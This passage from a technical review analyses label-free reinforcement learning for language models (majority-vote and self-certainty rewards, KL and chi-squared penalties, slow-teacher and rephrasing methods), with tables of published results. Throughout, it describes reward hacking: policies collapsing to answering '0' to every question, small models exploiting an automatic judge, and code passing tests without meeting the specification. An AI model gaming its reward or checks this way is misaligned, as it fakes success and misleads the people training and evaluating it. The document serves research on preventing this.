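A much weaker penalty could stop a rare answer from spreading to every question. Suppose the starting model answers "1" once in 10,000 rollouts. Even if "1" won every vote, with a $\beta$ of 0.11 the best policy would give that answer in less than half of its responses. The same penalty would let a wrong answer rise from 40% to more than 99.9%. A moderate penalty might therefore prevent the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw while barely reducing error amplification. It would also fail to prevent collapse if the default answer were already common on hard problems, since an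 answer that starts at 2% could still reach 99%.

Published runs use much smaller values. Shafayat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, and *No Free Lunch* used 0.005.

These values can't be put directly into $e^{1/\beta}$, because programs apply the penalty in different ways. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. If a program gives the reward once per response but penalizes the average divergence per token, a $\beta$ of 0.43 acts like 0.00043 on a 1,000-token response. GRPO averages both the policy term and the penalty over tokens, so length largely cancels, but it also divides the reward by the group's standard deviation. If that is 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.001 is equivalent to 0.0005 on the original reward scale. GRPO's penalty also leaves out the effect of a change in an early token on the divergence at later ones. With either kind of averaging, the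 published penalties are at least 20 times too weak to stop the rare answer in the example.

### Correlated proxies and extreme errors

Pinsker's inequality uses no information about the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues derived a bound that does, for a fixed proxy whose correlation with the true reward is $\rho > 0$ under the base policy:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

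$\Delta J$ is the change in average reward from the base policy to $\pi$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}} - 1)^2$ over the base policy's responses. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. The square-root term is the most that a policy this far from the base policy could gain from the unrelated part alone. Any further gain in the proxy must come with a gain in the true reward.

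The earlier set of four problems had a correlation of 0.39 and an accuracy of 75%. Suppose training with the original votes moves the policy to $\chi^2 = 0.04$, where the vote reward can rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If it rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the bound still allows accuracy to fall by about nine points. If it rises by 0.19, accuracy can't have fallen. A weakly correlated proxy therefore gives a useful guarantee only when training raises it by nearly the maximum possible for the distance the policy has moved.

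Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of KL because it grows much faster when a rare response becomes dominant. If a policy always gives an answer that initially had a probability of one in 10,000, the KL divergence is at least 9.2, while the chi-squared divergence is at least 9,999. For majority voting, the practical difficulty is that estimating $\rho$ requires correct answers. The bound also assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't cover votes that change with the policy.

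KL penalties can fail completely when a reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. With such errors, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the base model and being no more useful. Suppose the chance that the reward for a base model response is too high by more than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above one million then occur once in $10^{12}$ responses. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 responses gains at least 100 in average reward, at a divergence of only 0.0017 nats.

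This problem matters less for internal rewards than for learned reward models. Of the common internal rewards, only self-certainty has no upper limit, so only it could have heavy-tailed errors. GRPO also caps the advantage of any one rollout at $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of eight, however large its reward. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, for which a KL penalty works better.

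### Stopping early and choosing easier problems

The simplest measure is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to choose when to stop. Because accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on all the test sets, the chosen model was close to its best on each of them. At its peak, Self-Rewarded Training reached about 75% of the final accuracy of gold training, which was still improving.

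Early stopping preserves the gains but does not extend them. The saved checkpoint still contains any wrong answers the model has already become sure of. The method also needs some problems with known answers, since signals computed without labels can't reliably locate the peak in performance.

Another measure is to leave out hard problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the starting model's accuracy or by the share of rollouts that gave the majority answer, which requires no labels. With either selection, accuracy reached about the level of training with gold labels on the whole dataset. The paper describes the effect as preventing reward hacking in one passage and as delaying it in another. "Delaying" is better supported, because the run covered only three passes through about 5,800 problems.

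Selecting problems by majority share keeps some on which the model is confidently wrong, because a problem counts as easy even when 90% of the rollouts agree on a mistake. The researchers call their approach a curriculum, but they never moved on to harder problems, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained on easy problems could then learn from hard ones without collapsing.

*RESTRAIN* responds to low agreement during training instead of filtering problems beforehand. It penalises low-consistency examples and overconfident rollouts, and learns from the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one. This addresses the case where "0" wins with only two votes out of eight. The consistency penalty does not catch a wrong answer that most rollouts agree on, because consistency is then high.

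### Rephrased questions

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried to make agreement harder to reach without solving the problem. In one version of their method, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every training question, and the policy answers both wordings. The majority answer to the original question becomes the pseudo-label for the rephrased one, and vice versa.

The divisor problem could be reworded to ask how many rectangles with whole-number sides have an area of 360, counting 1 by 360 and 360 by 1 separately. If the word "divisors" leads the model to multiply exponents without adding one, the new wording may lead it to 24 instead. But a mistake that appears under both wordings still wins both votes, and answering "0" to everything still earns the full reward.

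The method was stable when Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH, but it collapsed when they used the English part of DAPO, which has about 14,100 problems. They suggest this is because MATH questions can be rephrased in more varied ways.

Much of the benefit may come from training on more questions. The researchers also trained a model on both wordings without exchanging labels, so each question's label came from a vote on its own answers. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, accuracy on GSM8K was 89.8% with the original questions alone, 93.5% with both wordings and 93.7% with exchanged labels. Exchanging labels helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct more on MATH500, where accuracy was 46.8%, 48.0% and 50.2% in the same order.

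### Labels from a slower model

Storing the starting model's votes made training more stable for Shafayat and colleagues, but stored votes can't improve as the policy learns.

The second version of *Co-rewarding* takes a middle course. A teacher model samples eight responses to each question, and its majority answer is the pseudo-label for the policy's own eight rollouts. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the policy's:

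$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the policy's parameters have a weight of 1% in the teacher's update at the first step and 0.01% at the last.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why a slowly updated teacher can help. A model trained on its own votes correctly worked out that $109 + 33 = 142$ and then gave 0 as its final answer. A policy that learns this habit gets no reward for it while the teacher still answers 142. The habit is rewarded only if it lasts long enough to enter the teacher's parameters. The reward would not prevent that, because a teacher that answered 0 to everything would reward a policy that did the same.

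The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on the English part of DAPO. The last row combines rephrased questions with the slow teacher.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.2 | 4.6 | 72.4 | 3.8 | 39.2 |
| Correct answers | 83.6 | 20.6 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 49.4 |
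| Policy's own votes | 73.4 | 9.2 | 78.6 | 11.3 | 42.8 |
| Votes on rephrased questions | 73.8 | 10.6 | 78.4 | 11.9 | 46.0 |
| Slow teacher's votes | 77.8 | 14.3 | 80.6 | 16.4 | 49.8 |
| Slow teacher and rephrasing | 79.2 | 15.1 | 81.6 | 17.7 | 48.6 |

Training with the slow teacher closed a good part of the gap between training on the policy's own votes and training on correct answers. On the harder AIME problems, both Qwen models still scored well below what they reached with correct answers. On GSM8K, the slow teacher did better than correct answers, with Qwen3-8B-Base reaching 94.0% compared with 87.2%.

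Updating the teacher also helped. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 80.6% on MATH500 and 94.0% on GSM8K with the moving-average teacher, compared with 78.0% and 88.4% when Zhang and colleagues kept the teacher fixed at the starting model. The extra accuracy requires generating a second set of responses at every step.

The fixed-reference guarantee does not apply to this method because the teacher, which changes with the policy, is also the reference model for the KL penalty.

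### Rewards for novelty and votes with tools

Rewards for novelty address entropy loss more directly than they address wrong answers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang et al., 2025) introduced EVOL-RL, which keeps the majority vote but gives more reward to responses whose reasoning differs from the rest of the group. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with EVOL-RL on AIME 2024 without the answers, reached 16.4% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% when trained with TTRL. Its pass@16 was 37.9%, compared with 18.5% for TTRL.

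Varied reasoning can keep alternative methods available for other problems, which may explain the higher pass@16. On the training problem, the majority vote still decides which answer counts as correct. If 6 wins the vote on the divisor problem, a novelty reward encourages the model to find several ways to reach 6.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses evidence from an external tool to change which answer wins the vote. A short program that tests every number from 1 to 360 would find that 360 has 24 divisors. If each rollout that the tool confirms counts as two votes, the three rollouts ending in 24 outvote the four ending in 6 by six votes to four.

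Such a vote can still go wrong if the model writes the program that the tool runs, because a model that has misread the question may write a program that computes the wrong quantity and confirms the wrong answer. A weighted vote also can't choose an answer that no rollout gave.

### Small training sets

In He and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable way to avoid collapse was to train on few problems. The threshold for collapse was somewhere between 128 and 512 problems.

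The measured KL divergence, 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, does not guarantee this safety. If the figures described whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy on the training problems to about 17 percentage points with 32 problems and 24 with 512. But the figures are probably averages per token, in which case they guarantee nothing for responses of ordinary length. A factor of two is also a small margin for separating a safe run from a failed one.

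The benefit of such training is limited too. Shafayat and colleagues compared a model trained on a test set's questions with a majority vote among 32 samples from the untrained model. Training improved maj@32 noticeably but by a fairly small amount, with larger gains on larger test sets. The smallest test sets may therefore be the safest to train on, but also offer the least to learn.

A developer could train a fresh copy of the model on each small set and discard the copy once it has answered those questions. This would prevent damage from carrying over from one set to the next, but no copy would learn from the others. Training one model on many small sets in turn would bring back the steady supply of new problems that Shafayat and colleagues think drives collapse.

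### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. consider collapse inevitable with internal rewards, whereas Zhang et al. report that training with a slow teacher was stable on every dataset they tried. The two claims are partly about different methods and are based on training runs of different lengths.

The table counts one question visit each time a run samples a group of rollouts for a training question. The counts are calculated from the batch sizes and the number of steps or passes through the data.

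| Run | Model | Steps | Question visits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own votes on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 | Peak, followed by collapse |
| Own votes on the easiest third of DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 1,090 | about 17,400 | No collapse seen |
| Own votes on 32 or 128 problems, He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 600 | 19,200 | No collapse |
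| Slow teacher on DAPO, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | about 300 | about 38,000 | No collapse |
| Own votes on DAPO, most stable settings, He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | about 1,000 | about 68,000 | Collapse |

The slow-teacher run ended well before the point where the best-tuned run with ordinary votes collapsed, in both steps and visits, so it can't show that a slow teacher prevents collapse indefinitely. But it does show an advantage over ordinary voting, because models trained on their own votes in the same setup collapsed within the same number of steps.

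The teacher's schedule makes it risky to extrapolate from 300 steps to longer runs. With $\alpha$ rising smoothly from 0.99 to 0.9999 over 300 steps, the starting model's parameters still make up about 22% of the teacher at the end. Stretching the same schedule over 1,000 steps would reduce their share to about 0.6%. The teacher would then consist almost entirely of later versions of the policy, and the original model would do much less to limit its drift.

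Some long runs with ordinary votes also remain stable. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH for a prolonged period, and it stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. The other combinations of model and subject failed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, lost accuracy on MATH with either reward while its training reward rose.

Ordinary voting on large, difficult datasets usually ends in collapse for the models tested so far. The evidence doesn't show that internal rewards must always destroy accuracy, and theory doesn't settle the question either, because answering "0" to everything is no longer optimal when the starting model supplies the votes.

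A decisive test would run the slow teacher on DAPO for at least 70,000 question visits, with several random seeds. It would keep $\alpha$ fixed so that the result does not depend on the planned length of the run. It should also measure accuracy on the training problems, where error amplification would show first.

### Outside checkers and a few correct answers

If the starting model strongly favours a wrong answer, none of the measures that keep the reward internal provide evidence against it. An outside checker can supply that evidence. A program that evaluates an arithmetic expression gives it the same score however confident the model is, and a fixed answer to every question no longer earns the full reward. For these reasons, He and colleagues consider outside checks more promising for long training.

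A task built around a reliable checking program may still be unreliable. A test suite may miss cases, and a more capable model may find more programs that pass the tests without meeting the specification. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original question. The repeatability filter in the self-play experiments is even more limited because it excludes ambiguous programs but doesn't check the model's answers.

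Existing text can provide another kind of check. Besides next-word prediction, He and colleagues describe a method that turns question-and-answer pages from the web into multiple-choice problems. People wrote those answers, so the method reuses existing human labels. Another method rewards a model when it can reconstruct the input from its own output, for instance by translating its translation back into the original language. If this were the only reward, a model could earn it by copying the input unchanged.

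Where no program can check the answers, a developer can add some problems with known correct answers to the training set. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the problems rewards matching the correct answer, and the rest reward matching the majority vote. A policy that answers "0" to everything earns an average reward of about $1-\lambda$. A policy that tries to solve the problems, and matches the vote 70% of the time and the correct answer 60% of the time, earns $0.7(1-\lambda) + 0.6\lambda$, which is higher only if $\lambda$ is above one third.

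A smaller share of labelled problems could still be enough in practice, because each one penalises the answer "0" as soon as it appears, long before the policy could give that answer to every problem. A larger share could also fail if the model learned to treat labelled and unlabelled problems differently. Shen and colleagues saw something similar when small models kept exploiting an automatic judge on unlabelled problems while training with gold rewards on other problems.

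Labels are most useful when they come from the same kind of problem as the unlabelled data. They are easy to obtain for school mathematics, and tests can often replace them for programming. Many other tasks have no easy check. Experts may need months to assess an informal proof of a new theorem, and specialists may disagree about a legal argument or a historical explanation. A long-range forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but too late to reward the rollout that produced it.
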